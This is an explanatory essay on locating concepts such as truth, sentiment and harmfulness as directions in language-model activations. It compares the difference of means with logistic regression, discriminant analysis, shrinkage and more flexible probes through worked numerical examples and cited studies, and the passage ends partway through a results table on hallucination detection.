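# When a more general interpretability method is not a better one

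## How do researchers look for a concept inside a language model?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers examine the numbers a language model computes while producing text, as well as the text itself. Much of their work concerns concepts, such as whether a statement is true, whether a film review is favourable or whether a request is harmful. If they can locate a concept among those numbers, they can monitor it, or alter it to change what the model does. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues suggest in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) that monitoring could be used to check for gender bias when a model screens job applications.

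The simplest way to locate a concept is to collect two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, and subtract the model's average activations on the second set from its average activations on the first. Many later methods include this subtraction as a special case, and researchers often consider that generality an advantage.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It computes a list of numbers for each token and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and its length is the dimension, d. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers and a dimension of 4,096. In this model, a ten-token sentence produces 320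 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers.

No layer starts the list afresh. Each one adds to it, according to a formula that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give in their survey of the field:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ. The attention term, Attn, brings in information from other tokens. The MLP term (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the numbers at each token separately. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a vector that an early layer adds can remain in the total at later layers, and experimenters can add their own vector at any layer and let the remaining layers compute from the altered total.

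An activation of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. A concept may lie along any line through this space, not only along a coordinate axis. Single units inside a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, as Barez and colleagues report, and no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual coordinates. A direction is a list of d numbers, scaled to length 1, that marks a line through the space. If v is the direction for a concept, the projection v · h measures how much of the concept an activation h contains. To compute it, we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products.

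Representing concepts as directions would also explain how a model could hold more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can contain a great many that are nearly perpendicular. The idea that models store concepts this way is called superposition, and it is still a hypothesis.

The idea that concepts are directions is older than today's language models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) credit part of its prominence to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector stood for gender. The strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept as a direction, has clear counterexamples. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers they add along a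 spiral. The weak form holds only that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim has a definite meaning only when the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the dataset are all specified. So researchers have to find out for each model whether it represents truth as a direction.

### Contrast data

Truth is a convenient test case because anyone can check the labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]". This is contrast data, meaning two sets of texts, or matched pairs, that ideally differ only in the concept under study. All the statements share a template and a topic, so grammar and topic cannot easily explain a difference between the two averages.

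Marks and Tegmark also had to decide where to read the activations. They gave LLaMA-2 models a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, then ran the same prompt with Toronto instead of Chicago. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded how much each copy shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Copying had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activations at the end of the statement hold its truth value. Poulis and colleagues also read activations at the final full stop.

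The two sets rarely match perfectly. For example, true statements about cities also tend to be more probable as text. In this dataset, a statement's truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. A feature that varies with the concept like this is called a confound. Marks and Tegmark countered it with negated statements. The correlation for these was −0.63, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false.

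Researchers choose the contrast to suit the concept. For sentiment, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) pairs prompts of equal length that differ in key words such as "great" and "terrible". Some behaviours have no clear opposite, such as backtracking, in which a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. To find a direction for backtracking, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) compares passages of backtracking with the average over the whole dataset.

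### Computing a direction

Suppose that a model had only three dimensions and that four statements gave these activations. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 1, 3) |
| Tokyo is in Japan | true | (2, 3, 3) |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | (1, 2, 0) |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | (1, 0, 2) |

The true statements average (3, 2, 3) and the false ones (1, 1, 1). Subtracting gives the difference of means, (2, 1, 2). Dividing this by its length, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, gives the direction v = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Projecting the four activations onto v gives scores of 5 for Paris, 4.33 for Tokyo, 1.33 for Chicago and 2 for Hanoi. Any cut-off between 2 and 4.33 separates the true statements from the false ones.

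The usual alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that gives an activation h a score z = w · h + b. The most common way to train one is logistic regression, which uses the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to turn the score into a probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Dividing w by its length also gives a direction.

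Both methods separate the four statements perfectly, but their directions are about 16 degrees apart. Marks and Tegmark point out that when a straight cut can separate the classes, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them. Here that direction is (1, 1, 1) divided by √3. Both true statements score 4.62 and both false ones 1.73, a gap of 2.89, compared with 2.33 for the difference of means. We can't tell from the four activations which direction is closer to whatever the model uses for truth.

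On real data, the methods sometimes find nearly the same direction. When Tigges and colleagues looked for sentiment in the first layer of GPT2-small, an early and very small model, the logistic regression and difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical.

### Detecting a concept and changing behaviour

A direction has two uses, which Karlekar and colleagues call measurement and intervention. Measurement means detecting the concept by projecting an activation onto the direction, which gives a score. To judge a detector, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose two new true statements score 4.0 and 1.8, and two new false ones score 2.5 and 1.0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible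 true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Calculating the AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off score, and guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

An AUROC near 0 is also informative. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes to plain city statements at every layer. From layer 4 onwards the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they nearly always scored false statements above true ones. The researchers take this as a sign that early-layer probes may capture surface features of the sentence rather than truth. High scores also need a reference point, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each one with what simple features of the input already predict.

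Even a very accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers change the activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + a v

The number a sets the strength. With a = 3, the Chicago activation (1, 2, 0) becomes (3, 3, 2), and its score rises from 1.33 to 4.33. Venhoff and colleagues steered models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in this way. Adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

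Ablation removes the component along the direction:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Ablating the direction v sets every activation's score on v to 0 and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. When Tigges and colleagues ablated their sentiment direction in a model classifying film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Unchanged behaviour is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues note that it does not prove the model ignores the direction, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

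An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies a value from another input's run:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

With Tokyo as the source, the Chicago activation moves by 4.33 − 1.33 = 3, the same shift as in the steering example. Hanoi starts from 2, so it moves by only 2.33, whereas steering would still move it by 3. The copied amount is always one that the model produced for some real input. Steering doesn't guarantee this, and Tigges and colleagues were wary of steering because a large push can move activations outside the range the model normally produces. Marks and Tegmark copied whole activations in the Chicago and Toronto experiment, while the formula copies only the part along v.

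All three formulas set the amount of the concept to a new value and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and in every case the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best one for steering.

### Estimates and held-out data

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess about something the sample does not show directly. The difference of means and logistic regression are both estimators of a concept's direction. An estimator's answer changes with the sample. In the invented data, Paris minus Chicago is (3, −1, 3) and Tokyo minus Hanoi is (1, 3, 1). These vectors point 78 degrees apart, and their average is (2, 1, 2), the difference of means from before. Someone who had collected only one of the pairs would have reported a very different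 direction for truth.

Real studies have more statements and far more dimensions. Poulis and colleagues fitted 4,096 weights to 1,116 city statements. With more weights than statements, a linear probe can usually reproduce any set of labels on its training examples, even wrong ones, so its score on those examples gives little information.

For this reason researchers divide their data. They fit the direction on training data, then use validation data to choose which layer to read, how heavily to penalise large weights and how strongly to steer. They take the final measurement on held-out data, or test data, which they used in neither step; Poulis and colleagues kept back 478 statements for it. Validation data have to be separate from test data because choosing settings is a kind of fitting. If someone tries 32 layers on the test data and reports the best one, its score is partly due to luck.

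Researchers have to judge how different the held-out data should be. A random split shows whether a direction works on more statements of the same kind. For a stronger test, Marks and Tegmark took directions found with the city statements and tried them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Interventions also need held-out data. In a held-out causal test, researchers intervene on data they used neither to fit the method nor to choose its settings. For example, Venhoff and colleagues tried their vectors on 50 unseen reasoning tasks.

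Researchers also use methods other than the difference of means and logistic regression. Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference of means for how activations spread within each class, and returns the plain difference when that spread is equal in all directions. Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that replacing an activation's component along it with the component from another input produces a chosen output. Researchers can also use a small neural network instead of a weighted sum.

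More flexible methods are sometimes, but not always, better at detecting truth inside a language model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared the difference of means, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, and chose logistic regression because it carried over well between kinds of truth. Marks and Tegmark had found the difference of means about as accurate as logistic regression in their larger models. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four probes and found that logistic regression did better than the most flexible one, a small neural network.

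## What does it mean to say that one method generalises another?

Linear discriminant analysis, distributed alignment search and small neural networks all have some claim to include the difference of means. Two methods are nested when one is a special case or a limit of the other. Researchers use "generalise" for several mathematical relations, though, and what follows from the claim depends on which one they mean. (They also say that a probe generalises when it works on new data. That is a separate property, and a method can have either one without the other.)

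### A limit

The discriminant direction is the one that linear discriminant analysis returns. Write Δμ for the difference of means before scaling, and Σ for the within-class covariance, a d × d table that records how much each coordinate varies around its class average and how pairs of coordinates vary together. Sadeghi and Becker work with the family

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ∝ means that w(λ) is the right-hand side scaled to length 1. The researcher chooses the positive number λ. When λ is very large, λI swamps Σ, the inverse is close to I/λ, and w(λ) tends to the difference of means. As λ falls to zero, w(λ) tends to Σ⁻¹Δμ, the discriminant direction, provided that Σ has an inverse.

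With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. The space splits into perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently, each with its own within-class variance e. Apart from an overall scale, the formula multiplies the part of Δμ along each direction by λ/(e + λ). It leaves the parts where e is zero unchanged, and as λ approaches zero, only those parts remain.

The four invented statements from earlier show this. Within each class, they don't vary along (1, 1, 1). The difference of means, (2, 1, 2), is 5/3 of (1, 1, 1) plus 1/3 of (1, −2, 1), and the within-class variance along (1, −2, 1) is 3. Setting λ = 3 halves the (1, −2, 1) component and gives a direction proportional to (11, 8, 11), about 8 degrees from the difference of means. As λ falls to zero, that component vanishes, leaving (1, 1, 1), the widest-gap direction that unpenalised logistic regression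 approaches on the same data.

The effect of λ depends on its size relative to the variance of the activations. The average within-class variance per dimension is about 0.01 in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. So λ = 1 is well towards the difference of means in Llama, but close to the opposite end of the family in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker also note that the family is a form of regularised discriminant analysis, which Jerome Friedman published in 1989.

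Ridge regression has the same limit. It fits a weighted sum to the labels −1 and 1 while penalising large weights. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that when the classes are equal in size, the weights approach a multiple of the difference of means as the penalty grows. They also compare two recent methods, PatternCAV and FastCAV. PatternCAV models each activation as its label times one fixed vector, and FastCAV subtracts the average of all the activations from the average of the concept's. Both return the difference of means, up to length.

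In these examples, only the family as a whole is more general. Linear discriminant analysis without the λ term does not include the difference of means as a special case, and the two methods only sometimes agree. A researcher who wants the benefit of both has to choose λ, and needs data to do so.

### A parameter setting

Some methods return the class average exactly at one setting. K-means sorts activations into k groups and represents each group by its average. With k = 1 there is only one group, and its average is the class average. A self-organising map goes one step further. It arranges the groups, called units, on a grid and lets neighbouring units influence each other. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Self-Organising Neural Discrete Representation Learning à la Kohonen*, give the update for unit k, which in words is

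w_k = (Σ_j A_jk × sum of the activations in group j) / (Σ_j A_jk × number of activations in group j)

Here Σ_j means "add up over all units j", and A_jk, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly unit j influences unit k. If A_jk is 0 for every pair of different units, the map reduces to k-means. If the map has a single unit, it returns the average. Fitting a one-unit map to each class and subtracting one result from the other gives the difference of means.

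At other settings the method returns a score instead of a direction that can be added or ablated. d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, trained maps of 15 × 15 units on the activations of a network that read painters' biographies. He scored how strongly a layer represented a concept such as "French painter" by comparing the units that French painters activated with the units that the whole dataset activated.

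A steering method can likewise include the difference of means as a special case. *SAKE* (2025), a method for editing what a model knows, replaces an activation h with Ah + b, where A is a d × d matrix and b = μ_t − Aμ_s. The vectors μ_s and μ_t are the average activations before and after the desired change. Setting A to the identity gives h + (μ_t − μ_s), which is ordinary steering with the difference of means. In the general version, A has almost 17 million entries to determine for a model with 4,096 dimensions.

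Authors sometimes claim generality more loosely. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) presents SAND as a method that "formalizes and generalizes" the use of activation differences. SAND takes the activation difference for each matched pair of prompts, scales it to length 1 and adds up the results. Nguyen and Leng derive this rule by assuming that the scaled differences follow a spherical counterpart of the bell curve, centred on the concept's true direction. SAND gives the same direction as the difference of means when all the pairs' differences have the same length, but it has no setting that turns the scaling off. On the two invented pairs from earlier, with differences (3, −1, 3) and (1, 3, 1), the two methods give directions about 6 degrees apart.

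On Llama-2 models, Nguyen and Leng found that SAND's directions were very close to the difference of means, even with only six examples. They reported accuracy gains over principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, SAND averaged 62.3% and principal component analysis 60.7%. This result supports using activation differences, but it does not show whether SAND improves on the difference of means, the simpler method it generalises.

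### A larger class of functions

A neural-network probe can compute any score that a linear probe can. A small one has the form

f(h) = u · max(0, Wh + c) + b

where W, c, u and b are trained numbers and max(0, ·) replaces negative entries with zero. Two hidden units are enough to copy any linear score z = w · h, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. The reverse does not hold. Suppose that an image classifier places tigers and zebras at opposite corners of a square, and lions and cows at the other two corners. A straight line can cut off any one animal, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones.

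A similar example motivates Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*. The standard tool at the time was the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction taken from the weights of a linear probe. Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the vector with a region of activation space, the concept activation region (CAR). They start from a density,

ρ(h) = average of κ(h, h_i) over positive examples − average of κ(h, h_j) over negative examples

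where the kernel κ is a function that grows as two activations get closer. If κ were simply the product h · h′, the density would be h · Δμ, the difference-of-means score. With a kernel based on distance, the positive region can consist of several separate clusters. In practice they fit a support vector classifier, which draws a boundary using only some of the examples.

"Concept Activation Regions: A Generalized Framework For Concept-Based Explanations" presents concept activation regions (CARs) as a generalisation of concept activation vectors (CAVs). It describes linear separability as "trivially included" in its assumption about how concepts cluster, and says of existing medical uses of CAVs, "Since CARs generalize CAVs, it goes without saying that they apply". The nesting supports this modest claim that CARs apply, but the paper relies on experiments for the claim that they are better.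 The experiments fitted both kinds of classifier to networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The regions were substantially more accurate on held-out examples, especially in the later layers.

Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret, because its benchmark is almost the same quantity as one of the scores being tested. They compared each method's scores with the true share of a class's examples that show a concept. The region scores correlated with that share at 0.86 to 1.00, and the vector scores at 0.52 to 0.74. A region score is the share of the class's examples that fall inside the region, so it nearly matches the benchmark by definition. A vector score measures influence, as the share of examples for which a small step along the vector raises the network's score for the class. The extra flexibility was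 also unnecessary in their own medical application, on prostate cancer grades. A linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, classified 90% to 100% of held-out patients correctly.

Later researchers kept using the simpler method. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, also describe CARs as a generalisation of CAVs. They studied how much the result changes when a researcher draws a different random set of comparison examples. Regions, linear classifiers and the difference of means all gave more stable results as the sets grew, in broadly similar ways. Regions showed no special advantage in stability, though this does not contradict the accuracy results from 2022. *ConEx* (2026), a recent method for explaining image classifiers, uses the difference of means, on the grounds that it withstands perturbations better than vectors from trained classifiers.

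### A wider search

A method can also be more general because it considers more candidates. A researcher picks an objective J(v) that scores each direction v, then searches all directions for the highest score. The difference of means is one of these directions, so the best direction scores at least as high on J. Distributed alignment search has this form, and its objective is higher when interchanges produce the chosen output.

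The best direction depends on J. If J is the gap between the two classes' average scores, the difference of means is best. On the four invented statements its gap is 3, compared with 2.89 for (1, 1, 1) scaled to length 1. If J is the gap between the lowest true score and the highest false score, (1, 1, 1) is better, as we saw earlier.

### From "more general" to "better"

The inference from generality to quality has several steps:

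1. The general method could return anything that the simple method could.
2. So the best result available to the general method scores at least as well as the best available to the simple one.
3. The general method returns its best available result.
4. The score measures what the researcher wants.
5. The data behind the score resemble the data on which the researcher will use the result.
6. So the researcher should prefer the general method.

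Step 2 follows from nesting. If F is the smaller family, G the larger one, and J the score on unlimited data from one distribution, then the maximum of J over G is at least the maximum over F. (When the simple method is only a limit, as in the λ family, the general method can come as close as we like to the simple method's score.) The two maxima may be equal. Sadeghi and Becker point out that if both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no scoring function has a higher AUROC than the discriminant direction, so a neural network would gain nothing there, even with unlimited data.

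Step 3 can fail because data are finite or because the search is imperfect. Let g* and f* be the best members of the larger and smaller families, and ĝ and f̂ the ones that the methods actually return. Then

J(ĝ) − J(f̂) = [J(g*) − J(f*)] − [J(g*) − J(ĝ)] + [J(f*) − J(f̂)]

The first bracket is the gain from generality, which is never negative. The other two are how far the general and simple methods each fall short of their best possible performance. Suppose the best possible AUROC is 0.95 for the general method and 0.93 for the simple one, but the general method falls short by 0.04 and the simple one by 0.01. The general method then scores 0.91 and the simple one 0.92.

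**Finite data.** The inequality in step 2 also holds for the score on any fixed set of training examples, so with a perfect search the general method can't do worse than the special case on those examples. In the extreme case, k-means with as many groups as activations has zero error because every activation is its own average. The general method can still do worse on new examples. The discriminant direction also requires estimating Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries when d is 4,096.

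A formula gives the difference of means directly. Researchers usually train neural-network probes and distributed alignment search in small steps from a starting point, and the training can stop at a poor solution. But generality sometimes makes the search easier. In networks that compress images, Irie and colleagues replaced a common running-average version of k-means with a self-organising map that includes it as a special case. The map learned faster than a well-configured k-means only at the beginning of training, but it worked well from all the starting points they tried, whereas k-means needed careful configuration.

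The difference of means maximises the gap between the classes' average scores, while the discriminant direction maximises J, the variance between classes relative to the variance within them. Changing λ therefore changes the objective as well as the amount of correction. Neither objective measures the model's behaviour, so even a perfect optimum of either one doesn't guarantee good steering.

**Different data.** Sadeghi and Becker computed and tested their truthfulness directions only on TruthfulQA. They acknowledge that they could not tell whether an intermediate λ gave a real gain or just a better fit to that dataset. Simple methods have this problem too. Schnoor and colleagues stress that a concept vector depends on the rather arbitrary choice of examples without the concept, and the difference of means changes whenever the average of those examples does. A more flexible method has more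 ways to use whatever separates the two training sets, including a confound that is absent from the data the researcher later relies on.

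## Why can the narrower method do better on the same data?

When both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the discriminant direction is the best possible detector, but only if the covariance is known. Researchers have to estimate it from their training data, and errors in the estimate can hurt the detector more than correcting for covariance helps it. The difference of means ignores covariance, so it avoids these errors. Which method does better depends on whether ignoring covariance adds more error (bias) than estimating it does (variance).

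### Bias, variance and noise

Let θ be a number we want to know, such as one coordinate of the discriminant direction, and let θ̂ be our estimate of it from a random sample. Write θ̄ for the average of θ̂ over all the samples we might have drawn. Then

θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − θ̄) + (θ̄ − θ)

The first bracket varies from sample to sample and averages zero. The second bracket is the same for every sample. If we square both sides and average over samples (written E), the cross term is a constant times something that averages zero, so it disappears:

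E(θ̂ − θ)² = E(θ̂ − θ̄)² + (θ̄ − θ)²

The first term on the right is the variance and the second is the squared bias. If we then use θ̂ to predict a new measurement y = θ + ε, where ε is random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with our sample, the average of ε² joins the sum:

expected squared prediction error = squared bias + variance + noise

No method reduces the noise. For a list of numbers, such as a direction, we apply the formula to each coordinate and add the results.

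The difference of means is a biased estimate of the discriminant direction. With more statements, it converges to Δμ rather than Σ⁻¹Δμ, which usually points elsewhere. But its variance is low, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions it requires estimating only 4,096 numbers, each a difference between two averages. Estimating the discriminant direction itself removes the bias but also requires the covariance matrix, which adds another 8.4 million numbers. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, so the discriminant direction eventually gives the better estimate, though the difference of means may be better on the dataset a researcher actually has.

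### One correlation in two dimensions

AUROC is not a squared error, so bias and variance don't simply add up to a loss of AUROC. But the same trade-off appears in an example small enough to calculate.

Suppose that activations have two coordinates, each with variance 1 within each class, and that the classes differ only in the first, so Δμ = (1, 0). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes and looks useless. If the two coordinates have a correlation of ρ within each class, the discriminant direction is

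Σ⁻¹Δμ ∝ (1, −ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 this is (1, −0.9). The second coordinate helps because it measures the random variation in the first. When a statement's first coordinate is unusually high for its class, its second is probably high too, so subtracting 0.9 times the second removes most of the excess.

If both classes are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the gap between the classes' average scores divided by the within-class standard deviation, and Φ is the normal distribution function. Any direction (1, −b) has a gap of 1 and a within-class variance of 1 + b² − 2bρ. The discriminant direction has a variance of 0.19, so d′ is 2.29 and the AUROC is 0.95. The difference of means has b = 0, so d′ is 1 and the AUROC is 0.76.

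Now suppose the true correlation is 0, but a small, unlucky sample gives an estimate of 0.9. The researcher computes the same direction, (1, −0.9). This time the second coordinate adds variation instead of cancelling it, so the variance rises to 1.81 and the AUROC falls to 0.70, below that of the difference of means.

| Direction | AUROC if the true correlation is 0.9 | AUROC if it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
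| Difference of means, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Half the correction, (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Full correction, (1, −0.9) | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Applying half the correction gives about three fifths of the possible gain and risks only a third of the possible loss. Still, with a single correlation to estimate, applying the full correction is reasonable, because it helps on average as long as the chance that the correlation is real exceeds about one in four.

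### Millions of correlations

In a language model of this size, each of the 8.4 million pairs of coordinates has its own correlation. The 1,116 city statements that Poulis and colleagues used for training supply only 4.6 million numbers. Chance alone will produce many false correlations. Even if no coordinates were truly correlated, a sample of 100 activations would show correlations stronger than 0.4 in a few hundred pairs.

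Inverting the covariance matrix then magnifies the errors. The inverse divides the part of Δμ along each direction by the variance in that direction, so the directions with the smallest estimated variance receive the most weight. *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) shows that the smallest sample variances are too small on average, and the largest too large. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and we have twice as many examples as dimensions. The sample variances then run from about 0.09 to 2.9, and the inverse gives some directions about 34 times as much weight as others, although all should be weighted equally.

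With fewer examples than dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse. As λ approaches zero, only the part of Δμ perpendicular to all the within-class variation remains. Sadeghi and Becker's derivation implies that every training example in a class then receives the same score, as happened with the four invented statements.

Statisticians call this collapse data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) credits Ahn and Marron with proving that such directions exist once d is at least n − 1, where n is the number of examples. A score w · h + b has d + 1 adjustable numbers, and we can choose them to give up to d + 1 examples in general position any scores we like. The classes would therefore collapse to two points even if the labels were random.

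Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured the damage in a detector of harmful requests. They computed a direction for harm at every layer, recorded how a request's score changed from layer to layer, and gave a seven-number summary to a small classifier. Their measure, F1, combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that are flagged; 100 is perfect. The discriminant direction scored 60 to 64 in three models when computed with the plain inverse of the covariance. The difference of means scored 85.5 to 88.5, and even random directions scored 77 to 80. With shrinkage, the discriminant direction reached 86.3 to 89.3, slightly ahead of the difference of means in each model, so the covariance did contain useful information, which was lost with the plain inverse.

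### Shrinkage

Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance S with a simple target that has no correlations and the same variance m in every direction, where m is the average variance:

Σ̂ = r m I + (1 − r) S

The weight r lies between 0 and 1. To choose it, Ledoit and Wolf compare two errors. Let A be the squared distance from the target to the true covariance, and B the expected squared error of S. The target has bias but no variance, while S has variance but no bias, so the expected squared error of the mixture is

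r²A + (1 − r)²B

The error is smallest when r = B/(A + B), where it equals AB/(A + B). If A = 1 and B = 3, the best mixture puts three quarters of the weight on the target and has an error of 0.75, compared with 1 for the target alone and 3 for the sample covariance alone. Whenever A and B are both above zero, the best mixture has a lower error than either the target or the sample covariance, however crude the target is. Computing A and B requires the true covariance, but Ledoit and Wolf show how to estimate them from the sample, and show that the estimates work as well as the true values when there are many examples and many dimensions.

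Ridge shrinkage, which adds λI to the covariance, gives the same kind of mixture. If τ is the average within-class variance, Σ + λI is proportional to a mixture with r = λ/(λ + τ), so λ = τ weights the two parts equally. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 1, so setting λ = 1 halves the correction, changing (1, −0.9) to (1, −0.45).

The best setting on real activations was close to this halfway point. Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than dimensions and tried 13 values of λ, from a thousandth of τ to a thousand times τ. For truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means.

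Ledoit and Wolf's formula is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, but the most accurate matrix doesn't necessarily give the best detector. With only 100 training examples, Mohammad and Bayazıt obtained an F1 of 79.6 with the formula and 81.7 with a fixed ridge of 0.01, although they recommend the formula especially for small samples. Choosing λ on validation data optimizes detection directly but requires setting some examples aside.

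### Older results on simple classifiers

Statisticians studied this trade-off long before researchers began probing language models. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, a classifier that models each feature separately and ignores correlations between them. In that comparison, both methods produce a weighted sum of the features, so they choose from the same set of classifiers and differ only in how they choose the weights. With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it approaches the best possible weighted sum.

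Naive Bayes can approach its limiting error with far fewer examples than logistic regression, although that limit is higher. Ng and Jordan proved that the number of examples naive Bayes needs may grow only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas logistic regression can need a number proportional to the number of features. Naive Bayes estimates each feature's average separately, so keeping all the averages accurate takes few extra examples as features are added. Accurate averages lead to accurate classification only if most scores are far from the cut-off, which is likely when many features carry information about the class and are not too strongly correlated.

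In Ng and Jordan's experiments on 15 datasets, naive Bayes tended to lead at first, and logistic regression tended to catch up or overtake it as the training set grew. In a few cases, mostly small datasets, logistic regression never caught up. Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, ran further experiments and simulations and doubted that the pattern is reliable. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, returned to the question for linear classifiers trained on top of a frozen pretrained model, as linear probes are. Ng and Jordan also used logistic regression without a penalty, and picked a boundary at random when many separated the training data. Their result is therefore a warning about unpenalised probes specifically, and they note that penalties often improve logistic regression in practice.

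Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, came closer to the choice between the discriminant direction and the difference of means. They considered two normal classes with the same covariance and asked how badly each method can do. As the ratio of dimensions to examples grows without limit, the worst-case error rate of the estimated discriminant tends to one half, which is guessing. (They replaced the missing inverse with a standard substitute that uses only the directions of non-zero sample variance.) Their alternative, the independence rule, divides each coordinate of the difference of means by that coordinate's variance and ignores correlations. Its worst-case error rate tends to

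Φ(−c√K/(1 + K))

Here c is the smallest allowed distance between the classes, in units that take the covariance into account, and K is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along any direction after each coordinate is rescaled to variance 1. If K = 1, there are no correlations and the formula gives Φ(−c/2), the lowest possible error rate, but the guarantee weakens as K grows.

The two-dimensional example is this worst case. With a correlation of 0.9, the variances along the two diagonals are 1.9 and 0.1, so K is 19, and c is 2.29. The formula gives an error rate of 31%, which matches the difference of means in that example, while the true discriminant direction has an error rate of 13%. Most problems are less difficult than the worst case. Bickel and Levina mention a leukaemia dataset with K of roughly 30 in which the independence rule did much better than the estimated discriminant.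 But if every pair of features has the same positive correlation, K increases with the number of features, and the independence rule's worst-case error rate also rises to that of guessing.

Errors in the estimated class averages matter too. Bickel and Levina assumed that the true averages approach zero at later coordinates, and they shrank their estimates to match. Fan and Fan showed that without such measures, the independence rule can be as bad as guessing when it uses every feature, because thousands of small errors in the averages accumulate. In 4,096 dimensions, the difference of means still has some variance, though less than the discriminant direction.

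### Detecting hallucinations

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared simple and elaborate methods for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or lack support. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), the dialogues in HaluEval (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). The models read answers supplied with the datasets rather than writing their own. Lee, Seo and Lim took the last token's activation at whichever layer worked best. They used five-fold cross-validation, fitting each method on four fifths of the data and scoring it on the rest, until every fifth had served as test data. The results below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

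| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whitening, then penalised logistic regression | 0.790 |
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |

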